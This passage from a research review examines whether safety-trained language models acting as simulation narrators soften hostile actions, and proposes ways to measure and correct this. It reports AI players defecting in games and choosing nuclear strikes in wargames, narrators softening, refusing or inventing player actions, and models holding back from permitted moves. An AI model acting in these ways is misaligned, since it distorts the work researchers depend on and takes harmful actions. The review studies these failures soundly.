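The middle column shows how much of the gap between separate agents and the script comes from knowledge alone. Letting the agents see each other's goals closed nine tenths of the gap for Mixtral but only a third for GPT-3.5. The rest could come from agreeableness, or from a single author's ability to plan a scene from start to finish, which two agents taking turns lack.

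In one kind of scene, two strangers at a party try to find out whether they have a friend in common. Success depends on information, and agents with shared knowledge did about as well as the scriptwriter. The scriptwriter tended to use its information early. On average, the friend's name came up 13% of the way through a script, compared with 39% of the way through a conversation between separate agents.

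The other scene was a haggle over a second-hand item. Even with shared knowledge, separate agents did much worse than the scriptwriter. The scriptwriter's scenes ended in a sale 94% of the time, compared with 30% for separate agents, who often walked away when a deal looked unlikely. This is the most striking figure in the literature suggesting that simulations may produce too many amicable settlements, but it needs careful interpretation.

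Nobody ran the same negotiations with people, so the true rate of agreement could be between the two simulated rates or outside them. A buyer who wants to pay $80 and a seller who wants $100 may well settle at $90, and separate agents that give up too early would understate how often people agree.

The prompts also differed. The separate agents' prompts, with or without shared knowledge, listed reasons for leaving the conversation, including boredom and lost patience. The scriptwriter's prompt only explained how to record that a character had left. An agent given reasons to leave will presumably leave more often, which could partly explain both the gap in deals and why shared knowledge did not close it.

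The scriptwriter's habits also transferred easily through training. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 on 1,252 of its own scripts, then used it to run separate agents that knew only their own side. These agents made a deal 93% of the time, up from 30%. They barely improved in the party scene, because guessing the friend's name works only for someone who already knows it. Agents trained on narrated scenes could learn to settle without learning how to negotiate.

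A Concordia narrator has less control than this scriptwriter because player agents state what they attempt, but it sees more than any single character and decides how things end. Its effect might therefore fall between those of separate agents and a full script, though nobody has tested this. Both models in the experiment are also several generations old.

Readers can't always tell which arrangement a published simulation used. The paper on Generative Agents, a well-known simulation of a small town (Park and colleagues, 2023), did not specify whether one model wrote both sides of its conversations. *Is this the real life?* had to check the code, and found that the first version of Generative Agents worked much like its own scripts.

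### Group chats with little disagreement

Bian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, simulated chatrooms without a narrator. Each chatroom had between two and 32 simulated people, each with a social role, who took turns discussing a shared topic. Eight models from the GPT, Llama and DeepSeek families produced 4,400 chats, which the researchers compared with two collections of conversations between paid online workers.

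A word-based program rated how positive each message sounded. The models' messages were more positive than the human ones (p < 0.0001), except that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did not differ from people in one of the two human collections (p = 0.971). The models also used fewer words of disagreement and negation. Messages from Llama 3.1, the only model tested with more than eight participants, grew steadily more positive as the group grew beyond five.

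The p-values show that the difference is real but give little indication of its size. With about 179,000 model messages and 320,000 human ones, even a very slight difference in tone would be statistically significant. A positive message also isn't necessarily cooperative. For example, "Wonderful, I'll take all ten sacks" would get a high score for positivity.

The choice of topics makes the lack of disagreement more convincing. Thirty of the 50 topics in each setting were debate questions, such as whether national security requires government surveillance, while the human conversations were mostly friendly talk between strangers, so one would expect more disagreement in the simulated chats. However, the simulated speakers had nothing at stake. Bian and colleagues describe the setting as free of tension and say it leaves open how agents behave when they compete for scarce resources, which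 is the situation in most studies of cooperation.

The simulated people also had unusual jobs. When the models invented the roles themselves, at most 6.4% were farm workers or people in elementary jobs, though such work accounts for about 40% of employment worldwide. Between 27% and 62% were professionals, compared with about 10% in reality. A designer who lets a model populate Oxley and Marden could get two villages of teachers and marketing managers, who would have fewer reasons to fight over grain from the start.

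To find the source of the cheerfulness, Bian and colleagues examined PRISM and UltraFeedback, two datasets of scored answers that developers use in preference training. They counted an answer as preferred if it scored above the middle of the scale. Preferred answers were more positive than the others in both datasets, and the gap was larger in PRISM, where people scored the answers, than in UltraFeedback, where an AI system did. A model trained on such scores could learn to use a pleasant tone because pleasant answers tend to score higher.

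Comparing winning and losing answers could show whether raters reward peace, but this comparison does not, because Bian and colleagues did not pair answers to the same question. An answer that apologises and fails to help will sound negative and get a low score, but raters may have disliked only the failure. The datasets also consist mainly of requests to an assistant, so they provide little evidence of whether a rater would prefer a story in which the thief repents. Bian and colleagues call the link between training and tone correlational.

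Their own results complicate the idea that more post-training makes a model sound more positive. An older GPT-3.5 model, which they describe as having only limited alignment to human values, also sounded more positive than people. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-Reasoner, overstated positivity the least of the eight, though developers had given them more post-training.

### Players that defect when code keeps the score

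A peaceful simulation may also owe its peace to the player agents. Game experiments test this directly, since they have no narrator.

The results are mixed. In *Nicer Than Humans* (2025), Fontana, Pierri and Aiello found that earlier models were more forgiving than people in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and slower to retaliate. In the GovSim simulation (Piatti and colleagues, 2024), where agents share a resource such as a fishing lake, many models used the resource up. Models playing governments have also escalated some simulated international crises.

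*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, most of them released in 2025, in four games that reward selfishness in the short run. In one-shot games the newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned before answering. Only GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time, and in the public goods game it free-rode in about 80% of cases. Some of its cooperation came from chance rather than kindness, because it sometimes recognised that defecting was the better move but chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

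These models have all had safety training, so safety training evidently does not make a model cooperate in every role. But Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximise its own points, so they tested how the models behave when asked to be selfish. A player agent described as a kindly baker might behave quite differently.

The more useful result for narrators came when Tewolde and colleagues changed the rules around the game. They rescaled the average payoff so that 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates fully:

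| Rules added to the game | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| New partners each round, with a long record of everyone's past | 0.23 |
| New partners each round, with only the partner's own record | 0.32 |
| Same partners for repeated rounds | 0.59 |
| A mediator that can act for the players | 0.70 |
| Contracts with payments that depend on what each player does | 0.80 |

The same models, with the same selfish instruction, went from almost no cooperation to a great deal of it because the rules had made cooperation advantageous. They had not become nicer, since their written reasoning mostly appealed to self-interest.

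The narrator largely determines the rules of a simulated world. If it never lets agents gain by breaking a promise, a promise works much like an enforceable contract, and agents that notice this have a selfish reason to make promises and rely on them. If it lets agents forget who cheated them, it removes the memory that sustains cooperation in repeated play. The table shows that cooperation can change greatly without any change in the players' character, so a narrator could cause a large change even if it never softened a theft. Nobody has tested whether narrators' habits have effects this large.

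These games can't show whether narrators are biased. A model that defects ruthlessly as a player might still describe other people's betrayals gently, since the two tasks come with different instructions and probably resemble different parts of its training. For the same reason, a model that forgives as a player won't necessarily be a forgiving narrator. The games do give a rough idea of how many hostile attempts a narrator might face. With selfish modern agents the number could be very high, so a gentle narrator could hide more of them.

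### The range the evidence allows

Even without measurements, the overstatement in a single round has a limit, because a narrator can't turn more attempts from hostile to peaceful than there are hostile attempts. If a tenth of attempts are hostile, it can overstate cooperation by at most 10 percentage points. If nearly all are hostile, as with the newer models in one-shot games, it could in principle make the society look almost entirely cooperative. This limit doesn't hold over several rounds, because a peaceful past can also change what the agents attempt.

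The 14 points from the customer studies fit easily within these limits. In a society where 40% of attempts are hostile, a narrator would have to soften a little over a third of them to raise the score by that much. That is possible, but no study shows that narrators do it. The 64-point gap in haggling is no better as an estimate, because it compares two kinds of simulation with each other rather than with people.

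There is therefore no defensible estimate of how much a narrator's safety training inflates cooperation, not even a range narrower than the arithmetic limits. Even the direction isn't certain, since a gentle narrator can also lower the cooperation score. A researcher whose simulation shows 70% cooperation cannot look up a correction to subtract, and would have to measure the narrator's effect in that simulation.

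## How can the bias be detected and corrected for?

Researchers can measure a narrator's bias by giving it attempted actions whose correct outcomes they know and counting how often it writes something milder. They can then use those counts to partly correct a cooperation score. Published studies have tried several of these steps on related problems, such as AI referees for role-playing games, but no known study has combined them to measure how often a narrator softens hostility.

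### A fixed list of attempts

In an ordinary simulation, the player agents choose what to attempt, so a peaceful log may come from their training instead of the narrator's. A scripted test replaces the player agents with a list of attempts that the researcher writes in advance. The researcher restores the same saved scene before each attempt, then sends the attempt to the narrator as if a player agent had produced it. Every narrator being compared gets the same list.

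The narrator must not influence which actions players can choose from. *RPGBENCH* (2025) tests language models as engines for role-playing games. The model ends each round by offering three actions, and a simulated player picks one at random. A conflict-averse narrator could do well on a test like this by never offering theft as an option.

The list needs hostile acts of different kinds and severity, from short-changing a neighbour to poisoning a well, because a narrator may soften some and leave others alone. It also needs cooperative acts, to show how often the narrator makes them fail. Each scene should make the outcome as certain as possible. If nobody is guarding the granary and the door has no lock, nothing in the scene explains a failed theft.

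People then read each attempt next to its resolution and choose one of four codes:

- faithful, if the event follows from the attempt and the scene;
- softened, if the event is milder than the attempt without a reason in the scene;
- reversed, if the act turns into its opposite, as when Ilse sets out to steal grain and ends up donating some;
- refused, if the model declines to write the event.

The coders should not know which narrator wrote which resolution, and two of them should code each one separately. Because most resolutions will probably be faithful, the coders will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, allows for this:

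κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is how often the coders agree and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. If each coder marks 80% of resolutions as faithful and the rest as not faithful, pₑ is 68%. Observed agreement of 90% then gives a kappa of only 0.69.

Suppose, in an invented example, that narrators A and B each resolve 200 scripted betrayals. The coders mark 75% of A's resolutions as faithful and 90% of B's, a difference of 15 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is

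√(0.75 × 0.25/200 + 0.90 × 0.10/200) ≈ 0.037

The 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, is about 8 to 22 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The result shows that A softens or refuses more betrayals than B, but not that safety training is the reason, unless the two narrators differ in nothing else.

The calculation also assumes 200 independent betrayals. If the list has 20 betrayals repeated ten times each, a narrator that softens one repeat will probably soften the others. In the worst case, all ten repeats of a betrayal come out the same, which leaves 20 independent results per narrator and an interval from about −8 to 38 points. Writing many scenes is therefore better than repeating a few.

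*Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest published test. In *Call of Cthulhu*, a horror role-playing game, the game master calls for a dice roll when an action is risky. Chen and colleagues gave 22 models the same 5,376 player statements and asked whether each needed a roll. Three of the models had drafted the statements, and experienced human game masters and players checked both the statements and the correct answers. On average, the models let 9.26% of the risky actions succeed without a roll, but demanded an unnecessary roll for only 0.08% of the routine ones.

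This is evidence of leniency towards players, but the test didn't measure softening, because the models never wrote what happened next. Chen and colleagues also left out social skills such as persuasion and intimidation, since human game masters disagree too much about how those attempts should turn out. A test of cooperation has to include them, because many betrayals involve only talk. Researchers could reduce the disagreement by adding facts to the scene, for example that Marden's elder has never caught Ilse in a lie.

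Chen and colleagues excluded 43 refusals, all from Claude models and mostly about medicine. This hardly matters among more than 100,000 answers, but a test for conflict-averse bias has to include refusals because they are part of the result.

### Stealing grain and repairing the granary

A narrator that makes half of all thefts fail may be averse to conflict, or it may make half of all attempts at anything fail. To tell the difference, researchers can pair each hostile attempt with a cooperative one of equal difficulty, such as stealing grain from the granary and repairing its roof. In the invented results below, each act should succeed half the time, given the details of the scene.

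| Narrator | Thefts that succeed | Repairs that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 50% | 50% |
| Lenient about everything | 80% | 80% |
| Conflict-averse | 30% | 50% |
| Lenient and conflict-averse | 50% | 80% |

A test that used only thefts would miss the last narrator's bias, because the narrator's leniency hides it. The bias is visible only in the 30-point gap between thefts and repairs. The results from *Call of Cthulhu* suggest that such leniency is common.

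*OptimismBench* (2026) asked 16 models how likely a plan was to succeed and, separately, how likely it was to fail. The two answers should add up to 100%, so a consistent departure shows which way a model leans. Fourteen models leaned towards good outcomes, while Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet leaned towards bad ones. Alignment training reduced the bias in all five pairs of Qwen models but made all four Llama models more optimistic. The benchmark tested forecasts rather than narration, but its results are a reason to measure each narrator's general optimism instead of assuming it.

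A hostile act and a peaceful one can also differ in how many people they involve. Stealing grain involves its owner, while a repair may involve nobody else, and models make more mistakes when several parties interact. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this with Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write orders for their armies and fleets, and the rules then determine the next position exactly. Given everyone's orders, GPT-6-Sol predicted the whole board correctly in 40.5% of cases, but in only 10.1% of the phases in which units move and fight.

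Most of the model's errors were small, and nothing suggests that kindness caused them. But a narrator that also struggles with scenes involving many people would make ordinary mistakes mainly in conflict scenes, and these could be mistaken for softening. The cooperative scene in a matched pair should therefore involve as many people as the hostile one.

A more closely matched pair of scenarios keeps the physical act the same and changes only its meaning. In one version, Ilse secretly carries ten sacks to her barn at midnight to keep for herself. In the other, she carries the same sacks to the same barn at midnight because both villages have asked her to protect the sacks from a leaking roof. If the sacks arrive less often in the first version, the physical difficulty of the task can't be the reason.

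The actions must also be worded in the same style. Chen and colleagues wrote each action in four styles. The models misjudged 3.63% of the plainly worded statements but 17.05% of those with an irrelevant, plausible-sounding reason, such as that rough bricks make a wall easy to climb. If the thefts on a list come with such reasons and the repairs do not, the narrator may let more thefts succeed because of the wording alone. The models also misjudged 17.00% of the statements written by a Gemini model and 2.11% of those written by a GPT model, partly because the Gemini scenarios were harder. A list by a single author, human or machine, could therefore give an untypical result.

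### Human game masters and rulebooks as a standard

Even a carefully written scene leaves room for judgement, since a real thief might lose her nerve. To estimate how often that should happen, researchers could have experienced human game masters write resolutions for the same scripted attempts, then mix these with the models' resolutions before coding. If the coders mark 10% of the human resolutions as softened and 25% of a model's, the model softens outcomes 15 percentage points more often than the game masters do. This use of game masters is a proposal; Chen and colleagues used them to check answers, not to narrate.

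Human narrators have biases too, so their resolutions can serve as a comparison but not as ground truth. They may rescue a character because the players like her, or expose a thief because it makes a better scene. They should therefore get the same instructions as the model, including whether to aim for realism or for fun. Coders may also recognise human writing by its style. To prevent this, a person could reduce every resolution to bare facts (ten sacks gone, buckle by the door, Marden not told) before the coders see it. A model should not do this step, because it might soften the text again.

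Where written rules decide the outcome, code can provide the answers. *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* did this for 76,369 state changes in text games, and Ni and colleagues did it for Diplomacy. Before relying on their rules engine, they replayed 33,279 human games and kept the 99.7% that it reproduced exactly.

They also had an agent plan inside a model and then carried out the same orders in the real game. When GPT-6-Sol had to guess the other players' moves, the agent held its territory more often in the model than in the real game. A similar replay would work for a simulated granary with hard-coded rules for locks and guards, but no rulebook can determine whether the elder should believe Ilse's lie.

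### Models as coders

Coding thousands of resolutions by hand is slow, so researchers may want a language model to do it, but this judge may share the narrator's bias. If post-training has made "Ilse loses her nerve" a likely continuation for the narrator, a judge with similar training may also treat it as likely and code it as faithful. Agreement between a narrator and a judge is therefore weak evidence that either is right. This concern is an inference from how developers train models rather than a measured result.

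Suppose the narrator softens 50 of 200 betrayals and the judge misses 20 of those 50. The softening rate then appears to be 15% instead of 25%, and any correction based on it will be too small. Averaging over several judges won't help if they all miss the same cases.

A judge can also be better at grading one model than another. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two models mark biology answers by Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Both judges were much worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones when grading Gemma. A judge like this could miss one narrator's softening more often than another's, which would make the first narrator look more faithful.

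Researchers can check a model judge by comparing its labels with human labels. *EcoLANG* (2025), a study of communication between simulated agents, had two people label 100 sampled instances to check its model judge. To test for this bias, the sample would need many hostile attempts from every narrator, and the people should label them without seeing the judge's answers.

Asking the judge narrow questions may also help. A judge has less room for leniency when asked how many sacks are missing and who knows about it than when asked whether the scene is faithful. Zhou and colleagues' automated grader overrated the agent's manner but not whether it had finished the task. Emotion classifiers would not be an adequate substitute, because the description of a quiet theft may contain no angry words.

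### Auditing a log

Researchers can look for the bias in the log of a finished simulation if the log records what each agent attempted and was told, as well as what happened.

| What to compare | What a mismatch may mean |
|---|---|
| Each attempt with its event | The narrator softened or reversed the act |
| Each event with the grain count | The narrator described a theft but never subtracted the sacks |
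| Each event with what the victim was told | The narrator hid the act |
| Planned droughts and raids with those in the log | The narrator left out threats |
| Runs started with runs scored | The researcher dropped runs that ended in refusals |

Some designs make the bias easier to detect. In *Doing Things with Words*, agents choose from multiple-choice actions, so an auditor could compare the chosen option with its recorded effect without guessing what an agent meant.

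Auditors should seek out hostile attempts instead of sampling turns at random. If a tenth of attempts are hostile, 100 random turns will contain about ten hostile attempts. If the narrator softened three of those ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of softening would be about 7% to 65%.

Researchers need to count refusals separately and note what they did about each one. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, warn that rewriting the prompt until the model complies can blur the variables under test. For example, if a researcher adds "be brutally realistic" only to the runs without a night watch, any difference in theft could come from the new wording instead of the watch.

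Berlaimont and colleagues recorded every prompt and log from the nine players who tried their automated game master. These records could be audited for bias, but they don't report how often the game master softened players' hostile actions. Players' impressions are not enough to detect the bias. Six of the nine said in a questionnaire that their choices had little or no impact on the game. A narrator that cancels hostile acts could cause that complaint, but Berlaimont and colleagues attribute it to the short record of recent events that their model received.

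Unlike a scripted test, an audit also can't ensure that the actions it compares are equally difficult. A theft in the log may have failed for a good reason, and the log may contain no equally hard repair to compare it with.

### Correcting the score

Measured defection, D, is the share of narrated events that are hostile, or 1 − C in the earlier formula. It depends on the softening rate s, the false-hostility rate f and the share of hostile attempts d:

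D = d(1 − s) + (1 − d)f

Collecting the terms that contain d gives D = f + d(1 − s − f). Subtracting f and dividing then gives the correction:

d = (D − f) / (1 − s − f)

If measured defection is 0.30 and the scripted test gives s = 0.25 and f = 0, the corrected figure is 0.30/0.75 = 0.40. With f = 0.02, it is 0.28/0.73, or about 0.38. The correction works only if s and f add up to less than 1.

Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978, when Rogan and Gladen published it for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for scores from model judges, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way. A screening test's sensitivity is the share of real cases it catches, and its specificity is the share of healthy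 people it clears. In the proposed application to narrators, sensitivity is 1 − s and specificity is 1 − f.

The correction is useful when a researcher has only the events, or only a score from a published paper. A researcher who has kept the attempts can count the hostile ones instead.

The corrected figure is less certain than the original, because s and f are estimates too. Lee and colleagues give an approximate variance, which in the terms used here is

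Var(d) ≈ [D(1 − D)/n + d²s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − d)²f(1 − f)/m₀] / (1 − s − f)²

where n is the number of events in the score, m₁ the number of hostile attempts in the scripted test and m₀ the number of cooperative ones. With 1,000 events and 200 scripted attempts of each kind, the corrected 0.38 has a 95% interval of about 0.33 to 0.44. With only 20 hostile attempts in the test, the interval widens to between 0.28 and 0.49. This assumes independent events, which is optimistic for a society whose members react to one another.

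Lee and colleagues also suggest running a small pilot and then collecting more examples of whichever kind adds more uncertainty. In this example, the best split would be about two hostile attempts for every cooperative one.

### Where the correction fails

The softening rate from a scripted test, s, applies only to hostile attempts like those on the test's list. Suppose a narrator softens 10% of petty thefts and 60% of poisonings. On a list with equal numbers of each, s is 0.35. If nine tenths of the hostile attempts in the simulation are petty thefts and the rest are poisonings, the real rate is 0.15. If the true defection rate is 0.40, the measured rate will be 0.34, and correcting it with the s from the test will raise it to 0.52, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected score.

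Using one error rate for different groups of agents can be even worse. Fiedler found this when correcting the biology scores with error rates shared between the two models. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The judges' raw marks made it look about 12 points less accurate, and the shared correction made it look 22 or 33 points less accurate, depending on the judge.

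The same would happen with the earlier schemers and brawlers. Their true defection rates are 50% and 40%, but their events show rates of 25% and 36%. Correcting both groups with their average softening rate of 0.3 gives 36% and 51%, which widens the gap between them and still wrongly puts the brawlers ahead.

Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's performance on each model separately, using Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1). For a narrator, J is 1 − s − f. The correction divides by this number, so a small J magnifies every error. If a narrator softens 90% of hostile acts, J is at most 0.1, and a one-point error in measured defection becomes an error of at least ten points in the corrected figure.

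No value of s can undo a narrator's effect on what agents attempt later. In the earlier example of villagers who copy what they last saw, hostile events fall to 13% by the fourth round. Dividing by 0.75 gives the correct share of hostile attempts in that round, 17%, but with a faithful narrator that share would still have been 40%.

### Testing whole runs

*Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (2025), a simulation study of hostility between groups, argues that validation of open-ended simulations "cannot be performed at the level of individual prompt–response pairs". The study instead checked the classifiers that labelled the agents' language, confirmed that each experimental change had produced the intended state in the agents, and repeated every condition with different random seeds. Its argument holds for effects that build up over many turns. But those checks wouldn't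 expose a narrator that softens events equally in every condition, so a study also needs to test individual responses.

Two proposed experiments could measure how the bias builds up. The first would run the same society twice from the same starting point, once with its usual narrator and once with people or code resolving every hostile attempt. Any lasting difference between the two versions, across many such pairs of runs, would include the effect of the agents' memories. The second would take less work. It would go back to single events that the narrator softened, replace each with a faithful version, and compare what the agents attempt next.

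*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 simulation studies and found that most compared their results with real data, but fewer than half checked whether the agents varied as much as people do. A match with real data can also hide a biased narrator. If the player agents are too aggressive and the narrator is too gentle, the two errors may cancel out and produce a realistic rate of theft. The simulation could still be badly wrong about what happens when someone posts a guard.

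Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, say that exploratory simulations should at least produce patterns that are stable across random seeds, prompt wordings and models, and make claims that evidence could prove wrong. Changing the model is the most relevant of these checks, provided the researcher changes the narrator's model and keeps the player agents the same. But if all the narrators have had similar safety training, a result could hold across all of them and still be biased.

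## Do base or less-aligned narrators avoid the bias, and what do they cost?

A base model would probably soften fewer of the player agents' hostile attempts than a post-trained narrator, but it might also invent violence that none of them attempted, and it would follow instructions less reliably. The evidence is indirect, because the best-known conflict simulation with a base model used it to play nations rather than to narrate. That simulation and several later ones also show that post-trained models can be warlike without any change to their training. Researchers who suspect that their narrator softens hostile attempts can therefore change its instructions or use rules for some decisions instead of switching to a base model.

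### GPT-4-Base in a wargame

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) gave language models control of eight invented nations, some of which wanted to overturn the existing world order. In each run, one model played all eight nations for 14 one-day turns. On every turn, each nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. Rivera and colleagues ran the simulation ten times per model from each of three starting points: neutral, after an invasion and after a cyberattack.

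Four of the five models were assistants from 2023 trained on human preferences, partly to make them less harmful. The fifth, GPT-4-Base, had no such training. The shares of hostile actions in the neutral scenario were as follows.

| Model | Non-violent escalation | Violent escalation | Nuclear use | Nuclear actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.78% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0 |
| Claude 2.0 | 1.74% | 0.03% | 0.00% | 0 |
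| GPT-3.5 | 11.02% | 2.00% | 0.21% | 1.2 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 2.84% | 2.58% | 0.20% | 0.4 |
| GPT-4-Base | 11.60% | 5.65% | 7.08% | 20.4 |

Messages count as actions here, so a model that sends many of them gets lower percentages. The counts in the last column avoid this problem, and GPT-4-Base's is still by far the highest.

The closest comparison for GPT-4-Base is GPT-4, which never used nuclear weapons. The two models differ in all of post-training, not only safety training. GPT-4-Base also could not take in as much text at once, so Rivera and colleagues shortened its prompt by leaving out the list of past actions and giving it only the narrator's account of the consequences. They report that the prompt changes they tested made no significant difference to the results.

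GPT-4-Base may have chosen actions almost at random rather than leaned towards war. Its rate of nuclear use was about 7%. A model that picked at random would choose each of the 27 actions 3.7% of the time, so any two of them would together make up about the same share. The rate also barely changed between scenarios: it was 7.08% in the neutral one, 7.09% after an invasion and 6.71% after a cyberattack. However, Rivera and colleagues found its written reasoning more aggressive than that of the other models, with one justification for a nuclear attack ending "We have it! Let's use it."

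A careless narrator would let Ilse steal the grain, but it might also have Marden burn down the granary for no reason.

Rivera and colleagues also computed an escalation score, which gives each action between −2 points (de-escalation) and 60 points (nuclear use). This score alone would have hidden most of the difference between the models. GPT-3.5 averaged 20.9 and GPT-4-Base 19.1, a difference within the margin of error, but GPT-3.5 reached its score through many small hostile steps, including about twice as many acts of non-violent escalation.

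GPT-3.5 was also the narrator in every run, but it had little influence on the outcomes because ordinary code adjusted each nation's military strength and other variables by fixed amounts for each action. GPT-3.5 then summarised the consequences, mainly for relations between the nations. Rivera and colleagues say in a footnote that they chose it over GPT-4 to save money and do not expect the choice to matter much. That is plausible when code computes the consequences, but they did not test it. If GPT-3.5's summaries were biased towards peace, they did not make GPT-4-Base peaceful, even though it relied on them more than any other player did.

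### Polite discussions that end in aggressive decisions

The post-trained models in this wargame escalated too. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5's score rose from 10.15 to 26.02 over the 14 turns. No model became significantly more peaceful during a run, and all built up their armed forces although they could have disarmed. Rivera and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the models learned this from writing on international relations, which deals more with escalation than with de-escalation. Like the defections in the game experiments, this escalation is evidence that post-trained models do not lean uniformly towards peace.

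*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared three OpenAI models with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The teams advised the American president during a fictional standoff with China near Taiwan. In the simulated version, one model wrote a whole team's discussion and then chose the team's actions, so it worked more like a narrator than the nations in Rivera's wargame.

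GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. In the first of two moves, all three models were more likely than the experts to tell ships to hold fire unless fired upon. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use a new AI weapon for automated targeting.

The simulated advisers rarely disagreed, even when the prompt stressed that the players had to reach agreement through discussion. Lamparth and colleagues call this "farcical harmony". Yet longer discussions led to more aggressive decisions, which brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts but made GPT-4o more aggressive than the experts.

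A simulation log can therefore contain a lot of polite agreement to do something violent. If a narrator had this habit, Oxley's villagers would stop quarrelling and then raid Marden together. Researchers would have to track both raids and quarrels, because a measure of tone would miss the raid and one of the missing quarrels might have prevented it.

Earlier restraint also had a weaker hold on the simulated teams. After a de-escalatory first move, the experts acted aggressively in the second move 65% of the time, compared with 73% for GPT-4 and 86% for GPT-4o. (The margins of error are wide enough to overlap.)

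### Objectives, deadlines and menus

Newer models have not become reliably peaceful. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides chose from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight options that were concessions.

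GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne suggests that training on human feedback made it reluctant to escalate, but that the prospect of certain defeat can overcome this reluctance. He adds that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this. Claude Sonnet 4's developer also trains its models to be harmless, yet Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, so such training doesn't affect all models alike.

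If a narrator's restraint worked like GPT-5.2's, the narrator might soften a theft in an ordinary week but describe one faithfully on the last night before a famine. Testing it only on calm scenes would then overstate the bias.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected similar escalation but at first didn't find it. Their AI players could make any move and set their own aims. The two nuclear-armed nations avoided war, even after one received extra tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear attacks began only when League and Dawson told that nation to settle the dispute on its own terms.

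They suggest that the game's objectives cause escalation, not the model's disposition, but they ran each version only a few times. Their design also lacked the set goals and the menu that Payne's had, and they say they do not know which difference mattered. Payne's scenarios did pressure the players, for example by telling a rising power that its opportunity might not come again.

A third design does not use a game. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models single multiple-choice questions about what a state should do in a crisis. The models rarely refused. They recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers, but nearly all of those answers recommended only the threat. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

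At that rate, two players who each made 16 independent decisions, about the average in Payne's games, would use nuclear weapons in just under half of the games, whereas Payne found that players used them in 95%. The rest of the difference must come from how players provoke each other over several turns, the scenarios, or the choice of models.

If the agents in a simulated society have not been told to want anything that others also want, they may have no reason to fight, whichever model narrates. The narrator is therefore not the first explanation to consider for an unusually peaceful result.

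### Stories that come to a standstill

Goals alone do not guarantee conflict either. *ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) turned 40 books and scripts into simulated worlds, stopped each story a little past the middle, and had six models in turn play the main characters from there. The characters had personalities, secrets and conflicting goals. Only seven of the 240 replays ended with a goal achieved. Most often the characters kept their goals, avoided irreversible steps, and waited.

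The replays were flatter and cooler than the authors' own continuations and left the central tension unresolved. Nobody made peace, so the replays resemble the work of a conflict-averse narrator but not a prosocial one.

Zhang and colleagues traced part of this to the models that played the characters. For 3,846 decisions, they compared the character's action with what the same model did without the personality in its prompt. In about one case in six, the model held back by default where the personality called for pressing on. This caution was only a tendency, since five of the six models still crossed a line, such as by force, theft or deception, in about four out of five cases where the personality called for it.

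A separate model called the worldkeeper decided the consequences of every action, so it was effectively the narrator. Zhang and colleagues used the same worldkeeper with all six models that played the characters. If it tended to make bold moves fail, it would have pushed the stories towards a standstill under all six, and comparing them could not have revealed this. Researchers could answer the question about narrators by reversing the design, keeping one model for all the characters and changing only the worldkeeper, ideally from a base model to its post-trained version.

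### When a language model decides whether there is a war

Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, tested a narrator with much more freedom than the one in Rivera's wargame. In their system, Snow Globe, players describe their plans in ordinary text, and a moderator, also a language model, combines the plans into an account of what happens.

In one test, the leaders of two invented countries, Azuristan and Crimsonia, both wanted to control the same province. Each leader was either a "dove", told to avoid war at all costs, or a "hawk", told to pursue the national interest even if it meant starting a war. Each run was a single move covering one year.

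| Leaders | Runs with armed conflict |
|---|---|
| Two doves | 1 of 20 |
| Dove in Azuristan, hawk in Crimsonia | 4 of 20 |
| Two hawks | 14 of 20 |

This narrator evidently could start a war when the players' plans led to one. The six hawkish runs without armed conflict do not show that it softened the outcomes, because the hawks were allowed but not ordered to start a war. The sample is also small. With 14 wars in 20 runs, the true rate could be from about 48% to 85%, and Hogan and Brennen warn against relying on the raw probabilities.

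The moderator's most common faults were repeating earlier output and inventing plans that the players had never stated. An invented plan can be hostile as easily as friendly, so inventing plans would not always make a society look more cooperative. But it takes decisions away from the players, as Ilse's unplanned confession to Marden's elder did.

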